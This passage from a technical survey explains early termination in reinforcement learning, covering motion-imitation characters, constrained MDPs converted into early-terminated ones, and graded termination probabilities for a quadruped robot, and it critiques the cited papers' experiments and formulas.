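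A more promising explanation is that skills differ in how easily the learner can improve on a fall. Ma and colleagues describe each skill by its *feasible region*, the set of states that lie on some physically possible way of performing it. This region is wide for walking, which people can do in many styles, and narrow for a backflip, especially at takeoff, where a small error makes the landing impossible. With random starts, a walker begins in mid-stride, upright and moving. A slightly better policy stays up for a few more steps and earns more on each of them than it would on the floor, so the learner can progress steadily from falling to walking. A slightly better backflip usually still ends in a crash. The easiest way to raise the return may then be to imitate the motion better while lying on the floor, and the policy gets stuck doing that.

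Ma and colleagues did not set out to explain the ablation, and no experiment here tests this account directly. But the account predicts that termination should matter less for bodies that seldom fall. *Self-Imitation Learning of Locomotion Movements through Termination Curriculum* (Babadi, Naderi and Hämäläinen, 2019) provides some support for this. Babadi and colleagues trained a four-legged wolf and two two-legged characters to walk. Their strategy for adjusting the termination threshold during training had less effect on the wolf, because, they say, even random policies could keep it from falling over.

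The final returns also don't measure how quickly the policy learned. A walker scoring 0.97 has almost no room to improve, so a technique could halve the training time without changing the score. On a walking task, Babadi and colleagues found that their method needed far fewer samples than training without termination. Termination may therefore be worth using for an easy skill even if it doesn't improve the final policy.

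### Bounds around the whole movement

Ma and colleagues replaced the short list of forbidden contacts with limits on the whole body, which they call *spacetime bounds*. At each moment of the clip, the character must stay within a certain distance of the recorded state, or the episode ends. One set of limits served for all the standard skills they tested:

- the centre of mass within 0.2 m of the clip along each axis
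- the orientation of the body and of every joint within about 40 degrees
- the hands and feet within 0.5 m

The ban on ground contact is a special case of a bound on the state. It excludes only states in which the wrong body part touches the ground.

These limits look loose, but Ma and colleagues use a small example to explain why loose limits can be enough. A point moves along a line with an acceleration of at most 2 metres per second squared. It starts at rest at the origin and must be back there, at rest, after five seconds. It must also pass through two gates. A third of the way through the five seconds, it must be between 0.5 and 2.5 metres to the right, and two thirds of the way through it must be in the same range to the left, each time moving at no more than 1 metre per second. The gates are wide, but most states inside them cannot be part of any complete trajectory, because the point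 could not have reached them in time or could not get from them to the next gate. A human body has many more moving parts and constraints, so Ma and colleagues expect its feasible region to shrink even faster.

Their reward is 1 for every step inside the bounds and 0 for the step that leaves them. Within the bounds, a close match earns the same reward as a rough one, so the policy learns the movement only because leaving the bounds ends the episode and prevents further reward. With a discount factor of 0.95, the discounted return is at most 20.

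Ma and colleagues compared how many training samples each method needed before the character could perform for 20 seconds without falling. Their method needed fewer samples than Peng and colleagues' on six of eight skills. Walking took 4.1 million samples instead of 23.8 million, and running took 4.1 million instead of 19.3 million. The other two skills needed more samples, with a jump taking 41.6 million instead of 25.7 million and a backflip 41.2 million instead of 31.2 million. The bounds do not account for all of the savings, because the newer policy also starts from the clip's joint angles and learns only corrections to them, a design that Ma and colleagues describe as much faster to train.

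The bounds have a clearer advantage for movements that an imitation reward lets the policy skip. One clip was a break dance with two jumps in which the dancer turns 360 degrees. A policy trained with the same system, but with an imitation reward instead of the bounds, left out the turns because attempting them risks a fall, while skipping them lowers the reward only briefly. Under the bounds, if the character fails to turn, the direction it faces soon differs from the dancer's by more than 40 degrees, and the episode ends. The policies trained with bounds performed the jumps.

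How tight the bounds should be depends on the skill. For a cartwheel, training failed when they were too tight, and loosening them beyond a certain point hardly changed the result, because there are few ways to do a cartwheel. For walking, looser bounds produced a visibly more relaxed gait. Loose bounds therefore leave room for new styles of walking, but an animator who wants a faithful copy needs tight bounds or an additional reward. When Ma and colleagues tried to create new styles by mixing a style reward into an imitation reward, most attempts produced either no visible style or a policy that was unstable or failed. When they added the bounds to the same mixture, every setting they tried produced a stylised movement without failure.

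### Changing the threshold during training

A threshold that suits a beginner may not suit a more skilled policy. Babadi and colleagues propose a *termination curriculum*, in which the threshold starts strict and relaxes as training goes on. Their condition uses the reward itself, which combines how well the character matches the reference movement with how close it is to a target speed, and always lies between 0 and 1. The episode ends at any step where

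r < R_min

and R_min falls in a straight line from 0.75 at the start of training to 0.5 at the end.

At first, an episode continues only while the character stays close to the reference. The character fails quickly, but with random starts these short episodes cover the whole cycle, and nearly all simulated steps are in states that a good policy would visit. As the threshold drops, the character can stray further and learns to handle states that would have ended the episode under a strict condition.

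Babadi and colleagues compared no termination, the curriculum, and fixed reward thresholds of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. All five strategies used reference state initialization, and each had five independent runs. Each character had to walk at 1 metre per second in episodes of at most 100 steps. The curriculum gave the highest average reward for the two bipeds. For the wolf, it did about as well as the fixed threshold of 0.75. That threshold made training unstable on the bipeds, which Babadi and colleagues attributed to its sensitivity to small disturbances. When the lowest permitted reward is 0.75, one poor step is enough to end an episode.

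They present these results as plots of average reward and, unlike Peng and colleagues, do not report a test with the thresholds switched off. If the average covers only simulated steps, a strict threshold automatically raises it by cutting off steps with low reward. This could make the strict strategies look better than they are compared with no termination. It does not obviously explain why the curriculum beat a constant threshold of 0.75.

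If the reward is the termination condition, the designer doesn't have to set a limit for each body part, but a good score in one term can make up for a failure in another. With the weights given earlier, a character that matches every joint angle and velocity while its hands, feet and centre of mass are far from the clip has an imitation score of 0.75, well above the final threshold of 0.5. Ma and colleagues find limits on positions and angles easier to specify than limits on reward, partly because a designer can picture 40 degrees more easily than a reward of 0.6.

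### How a strict threshold can fall behind

The largest of these comparisons supports loose thresholds. Li and colleagues trained their muscle-driven body on 972 recordings of people walking, turning and running, with distance thresholds of 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 10 m. After 2 billion steps, they tested every policy on 108 new recordings under the same rule: an attempt failed if the average error relative to the pelvis exceeded 0.3 m or the pelvis was more than 0.5 m from its recorded position.

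| Threshold in training | Attempts completed | Joint-angle error | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m | 66.1% | 8.6° | 436 |
| 0.5 m | 80.8% | 7.9° | 516 |
| 1 m | 90.1% | 6.0° | 614 |
| 10 m | 90.4% | 6.7° | 608 |

These figures come from a test in a conventional simulator that runs on a CPU. In the GPU simulator that Li and colleagues used for training, the completion rates were slightly higher, from 68.2% for the strictest threshold to 94.1% for the loosest, and the thresholds ranked in the same order.

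The policy trained with the strictest limit therefore did worst on a test more lenient than its own training. It did better on one measure, pelvis position, with an error of 6.7 cm compared with 7.3 cm for the 1 m threshold. The two loosest settings gave similar results on nearly every measure. Li and colleagues do not say whether they varied the limit on the 17 points, the limit on the pelvis, or both. A 10 m limit on the 17 points would have no effect, since no part of a human body can be that far from its own pelvis.

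This seems to contradict the 2018 ablation, in which removing termination ruined three skills out of four. The results differ partly because these recordings contain only locomotion, the one kind of movement that also survived in 2018. The amount of training matters too. Li and colleagues found that tighter thresholds gave higher and steadier returns up to around 100 million steps, after which looser ones overtook them. Peng and colleagues typically trained each skill for about 60 million steps, which took two days on an eight-core machine, while Li and colleagues can simulate a billion in about 20 hours on one graphics card. If the same pattern holds across such different bodies and algorithms, all of the earlier training fell within the period when strict termination helps.

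A designer with little computing time thus has more reason to choose a tight threshold than one who can run billions of steps. The crossover also fits a schedule that starts strict and loosens later, like that of Babadi and colleagues, although Li and colleagues tested only fixed thresholds.

The reason strict thresholds do worse is less certain. Li and colleagues suggest that they limit exploration, and observed that the policy trained at 0.25 m never learned to make fast turns in the time available. If a character swings wide when it first attempts a turn, the episode ends before it can learn to finish the turn. It also gets no practice at returning to the clip from 30 cm away, because it never spends more than one step at that distance.

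They recommend tighter limits instead when adapting a trained policy to a single demanding movement, because these can stop the policy from skipping the hard part, as the bounds did for the break dance. To train a vertical jump, they tightened the limit on the pelvis to encourage the character to leave the ground. A character that only bends and straightens its knees may resemble a jumper in its average pose, but its pelvis never reaches the recorded height.

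### Drift, objects and missing clips

A limit on distance from the reference pose is harder to stay within during long movements. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MIMIC-MJX*, trained a simulated rat on five-second clips and then had it follow three-hour recordings of real rats. Small mistakes accumulated, and whenever the body strayed too far from the recorded pose, they ended the episode, reset the rat to the correct pose, and continued from there. About 83% of episodes lasted longer than two minutes. Resetting this way keeps one early mistake from spoiling the rest of a long recording, and the share of episodes still running after a given time measures how stable the policy is.

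When a task involves moving an object, a character can fail even with perfect posture, for example by dropping the box it was carrying. *LYRIC* (Han, Meng and colleagues, 2026) trains a simulated human to pick up, carry and put down furniture and other objects by following recorded examples. An episode ends when the character falls, when a required contact is lost, or when the body, the object or the distances between them stray too far from the recording. Termination also filters the data for the next stage of training, because only attempts that reach the end of the recording are included.

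In a later stage, the character has no full-body recording to follow. A second network, the planner, predicts where the object and the character's pelvis should be over the next 30 steps, and makes a new prediction every 8 steps. The episode ends when the simulated positions are too far from the planned ones. Because the plans overlap, three or four usually cover any one step, and Han and colleagues average the error over all of them. This makes a single odd prediction less likely to end an attempt that is going well, but as with any smoothed error, a real failure may take slightly longer to detect.

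A limit on distance from the plan can miss a character's failure to move an object, even when the error is averaged. If the plan moves a chair by 10 cm and the tolerance is 20 cm, a character that never touches the chair stays within the tolerance for the whole episode. Han and colleagues attribute this to measuring the error on an absolute scale, regardless of how much movement the plan contains, and add a complementary condition to address it. One possible test divides the distance the object has moved by the distance it should have moved, and ends the episode if the ratio stays below, say, a fifth for two seconds. The test should apply only while the plan contains a real movement, or it would end episodes in which the chair is supposed to stand still.

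Each of these conditions lets some failure through, so designers usually need more than one.

| Condition | Example | A failure it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden ground contact | Torso or head (Peng and colleagues) | A hop in place of a backflip |
| Average distance from the pose | 0.5 m over 17 points (Li and colleagues) | One badly placed limb |
| Position of the centre of mass | 0.2 m along each axis (Ma and colleagues) | The wrong pose in the right place |
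| Low reward | Below 0.75, later 0.5 (Babadi and colleagues) | One large error offset by other terms |
| Lost contact with an object | Any contact in the recording (Han and colleagues) | A firm grip on an object going the wrong way |
| Distance from a plan | Error averaged over recent plans (Han and colleagues) | An object that never moves |

### Learning with a model of the physics

The policies in these experiments all learned from sampled episodes, without using the equations of motion. Early termination is less useful for some methods that do use a model of the physics, and it can hinder them.

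Some methods learn to predict the next state from the current state and action, then use those predictions to plan actions. Samples of a character struggling on the floor are useful for these methods because the model needs examples of falls to predict when one is coming and what follows it. If every episode ends when the character first touches the floor, the model has no data on what happens afterward, and the planner may choose actions based on wrong predictions.

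The implicit penalty can also become very small if a planner adds up reward over only the next ten steps. With a reward of 1 per step, such a planner would lose only two steps of reward for a fall predicted at the eighth step, while an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 and a long future would lose close to 100. The planner therefore needs an added penalty that rises well before the fall. Babadi and colleagues generated their reference movements with a planner of roughly this type, which searches ahead in the simulator. Its penalty grows as the centre of mass moves away from the point between the feet, so it penalises a loss of balance while the character is still standing. The planner found each walking cycle in less than five minutes.

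A planner can also account for rewards beyond its horizon by estimating the value of the states there. For example, plain early termination did not slow down the model-based algorithm of Thomas and colleagues. The difficulty therefore comes from short horizons and missing data, both of which a model-based method can avoid.

*Differentiable simulators* raise a different problem. They calculate how a tiny change in the policy would alter every later state and reward, and the algorithm adjusts the policy in the direction that raises the return. With early termination, the return is

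G = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵀr_T

where T, the last step of the episode, depends on the policy too. But T is a whole number, and a tiny change in the policy nearly always leaves it the same. The derivative therefore includes the effect of the change on each reward up to step T and nothing for the chance of lasting until step T + 1. The reward lost through termination, which teaches other learners to stay upright, is absent from the gradient. Stopping early also removes the later steps, whose rewards might have shown the policy how to recover.

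A designer using such a simulator can add a penalty that grows smoothly with the distance from the clip, so that the gradient steers the motion back towards the clip before it reaches the limit. Termination can still save computing time and keep the simulation out of extreme states, but the policy has to learn to follow the clip from the smooth penalty.

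## Terminating on any constraint violation

Straying from a motion clip only makes a character's imitation worse, but other limits matter in their own right, such as how often a robot may hit an obstacle. The simplest way to teach such a limit is to end the episode as soon as the robot exceeds it. Sun and colleagues turned this rule into a general method that converts a constrained MDP into an ordinary MDP, called the *early-terminated MDP*. Any standard learning algorithm can then be applied to it.

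### From a budget to a termination

Suppose a delivery robot has H steps to cross a room. Each collision costs 1, and the budget C is 2.

The conversion adds an absorbing state, s_e, for the robot to enter once it has overspent. It also adds a number b to the state, the total cost so far, because the robot's position alone does not determine whether the next collision will end the episode. The transitions and rewards then depend on b:

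next state = T(s, a) if b ≤ C, and s_e if b > C

reward = r(s, a) if b ≤ C, and r_e if b > C

Here T(s, a) is the state that action a normally leads to, and r_e is a *termination reward* that the designer chooses, usually negative. The first two collisions change only b. The third raises b to 3, and the robot moves into s_e and receives r_e.

Read literally, the formula gives r_e on every remaining step, but the proof and the pseudocode apply it once, at the violation, as a designer normally would. The pseudocode also contains a mistake, or perhaps an abbreviation, because it ends the episode at a violation but leaves the value of the next state in the learning target. Code that copied it exactly would truncate the episode rather than terminate it, and r_e would be the only deterrent. The definition allows no task reward after s_e, so the target should include the termination flag.

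### Why the best policy is the same

The proof sorts policies into those that stay within the budget and those that exceed it. A policy that stays within the budget never reaches s_e. It visits the same states and earns the same rewards in both problems, so its return is the same. A policy that exceeds the budget keeps the rewards it earned up to the violation and then receives r_e. The best return in the early-terminated MDP is therefore the larger of two amounts:

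- the best return of any policy within the budget
- the best value of (rewards up to the violation) + r_e among the other policies

Lowering r_e reduces only the second amount. Once r_e is low enough, the first amount is larger, and the best policy is the one that solves the constrained problem. If each of 100 steps gives a reward between 0 and 1, a policy that violates the constraint gets at most 100 + r_e, and one that satisfies it gets at least 0. Any r_e below −100 is therefore enough, provided some policy can satisfy the constraint. A much smaller penalty often works, for the same reasons as with terminal penalties in general.

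The penalty matters because the agent keeps the reward it collected before the violation. McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, criticise methods that only stop the episode when the budget runs out. Under such a rule, an agent can collect more reward by taking unsafe actions and accepting the early end.

### When outcomes are random

The proof assumes deterministic dynamics. From a given start, a policy then produces the same episode every time, so it either always exceeds the budget or never does. If chance plays a part, most policies exceed the budget in some episodes but not in others.

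A delivery policy that averages one collision per episode but has three or more in 5% of episodes satisfies the original constraint, which limits the expected cost to 2. In the early-terminated MDP, the policy receives r_e in those 5% of episodes, and a sufficiently negative r_e rules it out. Termination therefore enforces a stricter limit, which applies to every episode instead of to the average. McMahan and Zhu call this kind of limit an *anytime constraint*, which requires that the running cost never exceed the budget, with probability 1.

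Randomness also undermines a simplification made by Sun and colleagues, who include b in the state but consider only policies that choose each action from s alone. McMahan and Zhu prove that such policies can be arbitrarily bad under an anytime constraint, even with one state, two actions and two steps. Suppose the budget is 1 and the first step costs 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever the agent does. On the second step, a bold action has a cost of 1 and a reward of 100, while a cautious action has no cost and no reward. An agent that knows b can take the bold action whenever the first step cost 0, for an average reward of 50, but an agent that ignores b must always take the cautious action and gets no reward. The gap grows without limit as the bold action's reward increases.

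Their solution lets the policy see b and removes every action that might push the cost so far over the budget. They prove that, with random transitions and costs, the best policy for the resulting unconstrained problem is also the best under the anytime constraint.

The drawback is the number of combinations. With whole-number costs and a budget of 25, each state splits into 26, which is manageable. When costs are finely graded, the number of possible totals can become enormous. McMahan and Zhu show that the exact problem is NP-hard even with a single state, because it includes the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable items that fit under a weight limit. A neural network can take b as an extra input, but it then loses the guarantee.

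### Loose and tight constraints

A constraint is *loose* if the policy that earns the most reward without it would satisfy it anyway, and *tight* if that policy would break it. Sun and colleagues classify as loose the rule that a walker must not fall. Avoiding lava that lies between an agent and its goal is a tight constraint, because an agent trained without that constraint would walk straight across.

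Whether a constraint is loose or tight depends on the whole task. The same rule against lava is loose if the lava is in a far corner and tight if it is on the shortest path. Changing the reward can also change the category. For example, if the reward for speed is large enough, a walker can earn more by sprinting and falling than by walking steadily.

Termination is only a training aid when the constraint is loose. If the constraint is tight, the policy has to give up reward to satisfy it, so termination must lose the policy more reward than the violation would gain. A designer might distinguish these cases by training without the constraint and counting violations. If there are none and the policy performs well, the constraint is probably loose. Frequent violations are weaker evidence that it is tight, because training may have failed to find the best policy.

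### How much exploration termination can save

Ending the episode spares the learner from exploring states it should never visit. Sun and colleagues estimate the benefit in terms of *regret*, the total reward a learner misses during training compared with the best policy. For deterministic problems with finitely many states, they use an earlier theorem that puts the worst-case regret at 2H|S||A|, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. Some algorithm guarantees regret no higher than this, and no algorithm can guarantee less.

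Early termination replaces the whole set of forbidden states, S_c, with the single state s_e, which leaves |S| − |S_c| + 1 states. The worst-case regret without termination is therefore larger by a factor of at least

|S|/(|S| − |S_c| + 1)

With 100 states, 40 of them forbidden, the factor is 100/61, or about 1.64. For episodes of 50 steps and four actions, this gives a regret of 40,000 compared with 24,400. The factor falls to 1.04 with 5 forbidden states and rises to 9.1 with 90.

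Besides deterministic dynamics, this result requires that the cost come from entering a forbidden state, that the first such entry end the episode, and that the agent be unable to leave the set of forbidden states even without termination. The two bounds also describe different problems. The figure for the ordinary constrained learner assumes a constraint so loose that every policy satisfies it, while the figure for termination assumes 40 forbidden states. The ratio therefore does not mean that termination would cut regret by that factor in any particular maze. It also ignores the steps saved by shorter episodes, and in that respect it understates the benefit.

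### Limited state visitation

Termination keeps the learner out of forbidden states, but it can also stop the learner from reaching the states beyond them. If an untrained agent moving at random has a 10% chance of touching lava on each step, it survives 30 steps in only about 4% of episodes, so nearly all its data come from the area around the start. Sun and colleagues call this *limited state visitation* and consider it the main obstacle to solving early-terminated MDPs. The problem gets worse as constraints are added, and Chane-Sane and colleagues found that terminating on any violation failed on a quadruped with dozens of constraints.

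Random starts help, as they did for the animated characters, but not every task allows them. Sun and colleagues instead try to make the policy generalise better from the few states it has seen. They start from TD3, the algorithm Reda and colleagues used, which has one network to choose actions and another to estimate their value. They give both networks an extra input from a small *recurrent network*, which condenses a sequence into a few numbers. The sequence consists of the last few states, actions and rewards, with zeros at the start of an episode.

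This *context model* comes from research on agents that must handle many tasks and recognise each one from recent experience. Sun and colleagues treat each starting state as a separate task, hoping that what the agent learns from one start will carry over to others.

They tested the idea in a maze where the agent needs only its current position, not its history, to choose well. When every episode began at the centre, TD3 with the context model did much better than plain TD3. They attribute this to better generalisation, but the context model may simply make TD3 a stronger learner. TD3 with the context model also beat plain TD3 on 13 of 16 standard control tasks without safety constraints.

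### The maze results

The main maze test used a square 16 units wide. The agent started at the centre and had 32 steps to get around strips of lava and reach a target on the right-hand edge. It received a reward of 30 for every step at the target and −0.1 for every other step. The table gives the number of successes out of ten.

| Method | Easy maze | Hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| TD3 with context model and termination | 10 | 8 |
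| CPO | 4 | 0 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 1 |
| Plain TD3 | 2 | 2 |

CPO and PPO-Lagrangian both use an explicit cost budget. CPO restricts each update to policies it predicts will stay within the budget, while PPO-Lagrangian adjusts the penalty for violations during training. Each row covers ten attempts, so the differences among the bottom three rows mean little, but the gap between them and the top row is too large to be due to chance.

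Termination may not explain that distance. Sun and colleagues don't explicitly say whether plain TD3 also trained with termination in this test, though it did in some of their others. If it did, the improvement from 2 to 10 is due entirely to the context model. If it didn't, the table can't separate the effect of the context model from that of termination. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian also differ from TD3 in that they learn only from recent episodes. TD3 is *off-policy*, meaning that it keeps reusing old data, which usually lets it learn from fewer steps. In *MOPA*, a later version of the work, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2022) put the off-policy learner in the title and partly credit it for the method's efficiency. A cleaner test would give the same TD3 and the same context model an explicit cost budget instead of termination.

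The termination reward r_e in the maze was −10. An agent that wanders for all 32 steps without finding the target loses 3.2. If r_e were zero, an agent that stepped into lava immediately would lose only 0.1, so the lava would be the better choice until the agent discovered the target. With r_e at −10, wandering is better. The best policy would be the same either way, since an agent has to avoid the lava to reach the target. In this maze, r_e mainly helps the agent before it has found the target.

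### Termination without the context model

The clearest evidence for termination itself comes from experiments on a simulated one-legged hopper, two-legged walker and humanoid. Sun and colleagues trained each body with plain TD3 and with the context model, in both cases with and without termination at a fall. They removed the survival bonus during training to keep the rewards comparable. With termination, both methods learned to move the bodies, and the context model learned faster. Without termination, neither method succeeded on any of the bodies.

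But all three constraints are loose, so the experiment shows that termination helps a policy learn to walk, but not whether it can make a policy give up reward for safety. The result is also hard to reconcile with that of Reda and colleagues, whose TD3-trained walker learned to fall forward when they removed the bonus. Sun and colleagues added a termination reward of −1, which seems too small to explain the difference. However, they kept the bonus in their test scores, so the walker would earn 1,000 points just by standing for 1,000 steps.

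A larger test of tight constraints uses no context model. *OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes a software library for safe reinforcement learning that includes early-terminated versions of PPO and TRPO, two widely used learning algorithms. These versions end an episode when its accumulated cost reaches the limit, which is 25 in the tests. The library's benchmark page, *On-Policy Algorithms*, reports results after 10 million training steps. Each cell below gives the average reward, then the average cost.

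| Task | PPO with termination | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant with a speed limit | 2,802; 0.2 | 3,262; 12.1 | 3,099; 14.1 |
| Hopper with a speed limit | 1,643; 0.8 | 962; 14.0 | 1,714; 13.4 |
| Humanoid with a speed limit | 6,321; 0.0 | 6,624; 5.9 | 6,465; 0.2 |
| Swimmer with a speed limit | 33; 24.2 | 65; 28.0 | 65; 18.2 |
| Car driving to goals (CarGoal1) | 17.9; 21.6 | 13.3; 21.7 | 25.5; 43.3 |
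| Car pressing buttons (CarButton1) | 4.5; 25.0 | 0.3; 55.5 | 0.8; 37.9 |
| Point robot among more hazards (PointGoal2) | 6.1; 25.0 | 2.0; 41.2 | 2.5; 40.8 |

Termination alone produced policies for the ant, the hopper and the humanoid that almost never broke the speed limit and still earned most of the available reward. Ordinary PPO broke the ant's limit about 958 times per episode. Under termination, a policy that did so would lose nearly the whole episode, a large implicit penalty that the ant can avoid by moving more slowly.

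The policies with costs of exactly 25 did not learn to stay within the budget. On the button task, the spread across the results was zero, so the car used up its budget in every test episode, and the simulator then ended the episode. Ji and colleagues attribute these figures to the stopping rule. Outside the simulator, nothing would stop the car at the limit and its cost could keep rising, so a fair test of such a policy has to let the episode continue. The rewards in those rows are still higher than those of the other two methods, so the policies did learn something about the task.

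### Treating the budget as zero

A budget above zero complicates the method because, to decide well, the policy needs to know how much of the budget is left and how many steps remain. Sun and colleagues recommend adding both as inputs. They also propose a shortcut: set the budget to zero and end the episode at the first cost. The running cost is then zero until the episode ends, so the policy doesn't need to track it.

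They used the shortcut on three navigation tasks. In PointGoal1, a point robot seeks goals among hazards, with a cost budget of 25. CarGoal1 replaces the point robot with a car and has a budget of 50. In PointGather, the robot collects apples and avoids bombs, with a budget of 0.1, equivalent to one bomb every ten episodes. TD3 with the context model, trained to tolerate no cost, had the best combination of high reward and low cost on all three tasks.

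On the car task, they also compared the shortcut with the full version, which had the remaining budget and time as inputs. The shortcut gave a lower cost, as expected, but also a higher reward. The best possible policy for the full version would earn at least as much reward as the best one for the shortcut, because any policy that incurs no cost is also allowed under a budget of 50. The full version must therefore have been harder to learn, presumably because the policy had two more inputs and each collision affected the final outcome less directly.

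The termination reward, r_e, was −1 in these tasks. When Sun and colleagues made it more negative, the policies became more cautious, with fewer costs and slightly less reward, so in practice r_e can be used to adjust caution. According to the proof, the best policy should stop changing once r_e is low enough. The gradual trade-off suggests either that r_e was not yet low enough or that the proof's assumptions don't hold here. The second explanation is likely, since the goal tasks involve chance.

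The shortcut fails if the agent has to use some of its budget to finish the task. In Sun and colleagues' counterexample, the agent starts inside a rectangle with a costly border and has a budget of 1, enough to cross once. With the budget set to zero, every attempt to cross ends the episode. Whatever the value of r_e, the agent never sees the area outside, so it can't learn what to do there.

McMahan and Zhu give the example of a car whose fuel use is the cost and whose tank capacity is the budget. With a budget of zero, the car could not drive at all. They also prove that the best achievable return can drop abruptly when the budget shrinks only slightly. Before setting the budget to zero, it is worth checking that at least one known way of completing the task incurs no cost. If none does, training needs to use the actual budget, and the policy needs the remaining budget and time as inputs.

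## Terminating with a probability that grows with the violation

Ending the episode at the first violation can work when a robot can go wrong in only one or two ways. Chane-Sane and colleagues wanted to train Solo-12, a light four-legged robot with 12 motorised joints, under more than 60 limits at once. Each joint has limits on torque, speed, acceleration and how fast its commands may change, and other limits cover foot forces, collisions and posture.

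An untrained robot breaks at least one of these limits on nearly every step. Even if each of 60 limits held on 95% of steps, independently of the others, all 60 would hold together on fewer than 5%. If any violation sets the termination flag, as in the early-terminated MDP, a robot that slightly exceeds one torque limit loses as much future reward as one that thrashes at full power. The data then don't show which robot is closer to acceptable behaviour, and a small improvement brings no benefit.

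### A fraction in place of a flag

*CaT*, short for Constraints as Terminations, replaces the flag with a *termination probability* δ between 0 and 1 that grows with the size of the violation. This is graded termination. The policy maximises

E[Σ γᵗ(1 − δ₀)(1 − δ₁)…(1 − δₜ)rₜ]

where δₜ is the termination probability at step t. The product of the (1 − δ) factors is the chance that an episode would still be running after step t if each step ended it with its own probability. The original formula has one more factor of γ throughout, which makes no difference to the best policy.

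For a single step, the learning target becomes

y = (1 − δ)(r + γV(s′))

With δ = 0 this is the ordinary target, and with δ = 1 it is zero. Unlike the usual termination flag, δ reduces the reward for the current step as well as the value of the next state. A violation therefore removes a share δ of the reward the robot would have earned from that step on. Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) scale the reward and the discount factor in the same way in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, and describe the effect as a shorter decision horizon.

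A positive δ does not reset the simulator, so the algorithm keeps collecting data after a violation. This lets the robot practise getting back within its limits, and it avoids the problem of visiting only a limited range of states, which hampers methods that actually end episodes early. The algorithm multiplies by the average outcome, 1 − δ, which has the same expected effect as drawing a random number to decide whether to terminate, but with less noise.

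### Calculating the termination probability

Chane-Sane and colleagues compute δ as

δ = max over i of pᵢ × min(cᵢ/mᵢ, 1)

Here cᵢ is how far the robot exceeds limit i, or zero if it is within the limit. The *running maximum* mᵢ tracks the largest recent violation of that limit, and the cap pᵢ is the highest termination probability that violating it can produce.

Dividing by mᵢ puts all the limits on a common scale. Without it, a joint acceleration 100 radians per second squared too high would swamp a torque 1 Nm too high, simply because of the units. After each batch of data, the algorithm updates the running maximum:

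mᵢ ← τmᵢ + (1 − τ) × (largest violation of limit i in the batch)

where τ is a decay rate between 0 and 1. A batch contains 24 steps from each of 4,096 simulated robots, or about 98,000 steps. Using the batch maximum directly, without averaging, made training slightly less stable.

Solo-12 should not apply more than 3 Nm at any joint. Suppose that one knee applies 3.6 Nm, so the violation is 0.6 Nm, and that the running maximum is 3 Nm and the cap 0.25. If no other limit gives a higher value,

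δ = 0.25 × 0.6/3 = 0.05

If the robot receives a reward of 1 per step and could otherwise expect a return of 100, one such step lowers that return by 5. If the violation persists with γ = 0.99, the discount factor per step becomes 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.9405. The *effective horizon*, 1/(1 − discount factor), falls from 100 steps to about 17, which at 50 decisions a second is a drop from two seconds to about a third of a second. The robot's return falls from 100 to about 16.

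The same excess torque becomes more likely to end the episode as training goes on, because the cap on the termination probability rises and the running maximum of the violation shrinks. The table shows the effect of a lasting violation of 0.6 Nm.

| Cap | Running maximum | δ | Effective horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 Nm | 0.01 | 50 steps |
| 0.25 | 3 Nm | 0.05 | 17 steps |
| 0.25 | 1.2 Nm | 0.125 | 7 steps |
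| 0.25 | 0.6 Nm | 0.25 | 4 steps |

As the robot improves, the maximum shrinks, so a violation of the same size leads to a higher termination probability δ. A violation that was once moderate becomes the worst in its batch and brings δ close to the cap.

Taking the maximum over the limits, instead of adding them up, makes it practical to use many limits. If 60 small violations each ended the episode independently with probability 0.05, the robot would survive a step less than 5% of the time. With the maximum, it survives 95% of the time, and the designer can add a limit without having to soften the others. However, only the worst violation matters at each step. If a robot's torque already gives δ = 0.05, also breaking a speed limit that would give 0.03 doesn't raise the probability of termination.

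### Hard and soft limits

The cap determines how freely the robot can explore. For *hard* limits, on collisions of the base or knees and the force on each foot, Chane-Sane and colleagues set it to 1 from the start. For the rest, the *soft* limits, it rises from 0.05 to 0.25 over training. This lets the robot discover how to walk while it is still breaking limits, and puts it under more pressure to obey them later. Torque limits are soft, even though exceeding them can damage the motors.

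Violating a "hard" constraint does not always end all future reward. A collision is a yes-or-no event, so it has a violation of 1 and normally gives δ = 1. For foot force, the violation is the number of newtons over the limit. If the limit is 50 N and the running maximum of the violation is 20 N, a force of 51 N gives a δ of only 0.05. A designer who wants any excess force to end all future reward has to turn that limit into a yes-or-no condition too.

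### The changes to PPO

PPO alternates between collecting a batch of experience and updating the policy. CaT adds three lines between those two steps:

```
delta   = termination_probability(violations)
rewards = rewards * (1 - delta)
dones   = delta
```

The `dones` array normally holds termination flags, so the software must accept fractions there. Chane-Sane and colleagues had to modify their PPO library slightly for this. The method needs no extra network, whereas many methods with an explicit cost budget train additional networks to predict costs.

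The paper is inconsistent about the second line. Its prose describes multiplying the rewards by δ, but its Algorithm 1 multiplies them by 1 − δ. Only 1 − δ agrees with the objective, because multiplying by δ would let a robot earn reward only when it broke a limit.

### Results in simulation

Chane-Sane and colleagues first trained Solo-12 to follow speed commands on flat ground without any view of the terrain. Training took about an hour on one graphics card. The table gives the average total reward and the share of time in which at least one joint exceeded the torque limit, over four training seeds.

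| Method | Reward | Torque violations |
|---|---|---|
| Termination on any violation | 0 | – |
| CaT with every limit hard | 0 | – |
| N-P3O | 593.2 | 8% |
| CaT | 682.9 | 0.5% |

In the second row, every cap is 1, and the robot learned nothing even though δ still grows with the violation. With more than 60 limits, at least one is probably near its running maximum on most early steps, so δ stays close to 1. The lower caps let the robot keep at least three quarters of its future reward as long as it avoids collisions and heavy footfalls.

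The first row only loosely represents the method of Sun and colleagues, because it is CaT with a δ of either 0 or 1 and so lacks their context model, the component that seemed to contribute most in their maze. The zero shows that the rule without that model, which is the version a designer would be most likely to write, fails on this robot.

N-P3O adds penalty terms for the constraints to PPO's training objective. Chane-Sane and colleagues reproduced it with refinements from two earlier studies of legged robots. N-P3O struggled to converge with the full set of limits, so they grouped similar limits together and turned those on step timing and foot contacts into rewards. CaT handled the longer list and still did better on both measures, by margins well beyond the spread between seeds. They suspect that CaT learns faster because its rewards and constraints share one objective. If so, training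 beyond the 2,000 rounds in the comparison might narrow the gap.

### The obstacle course

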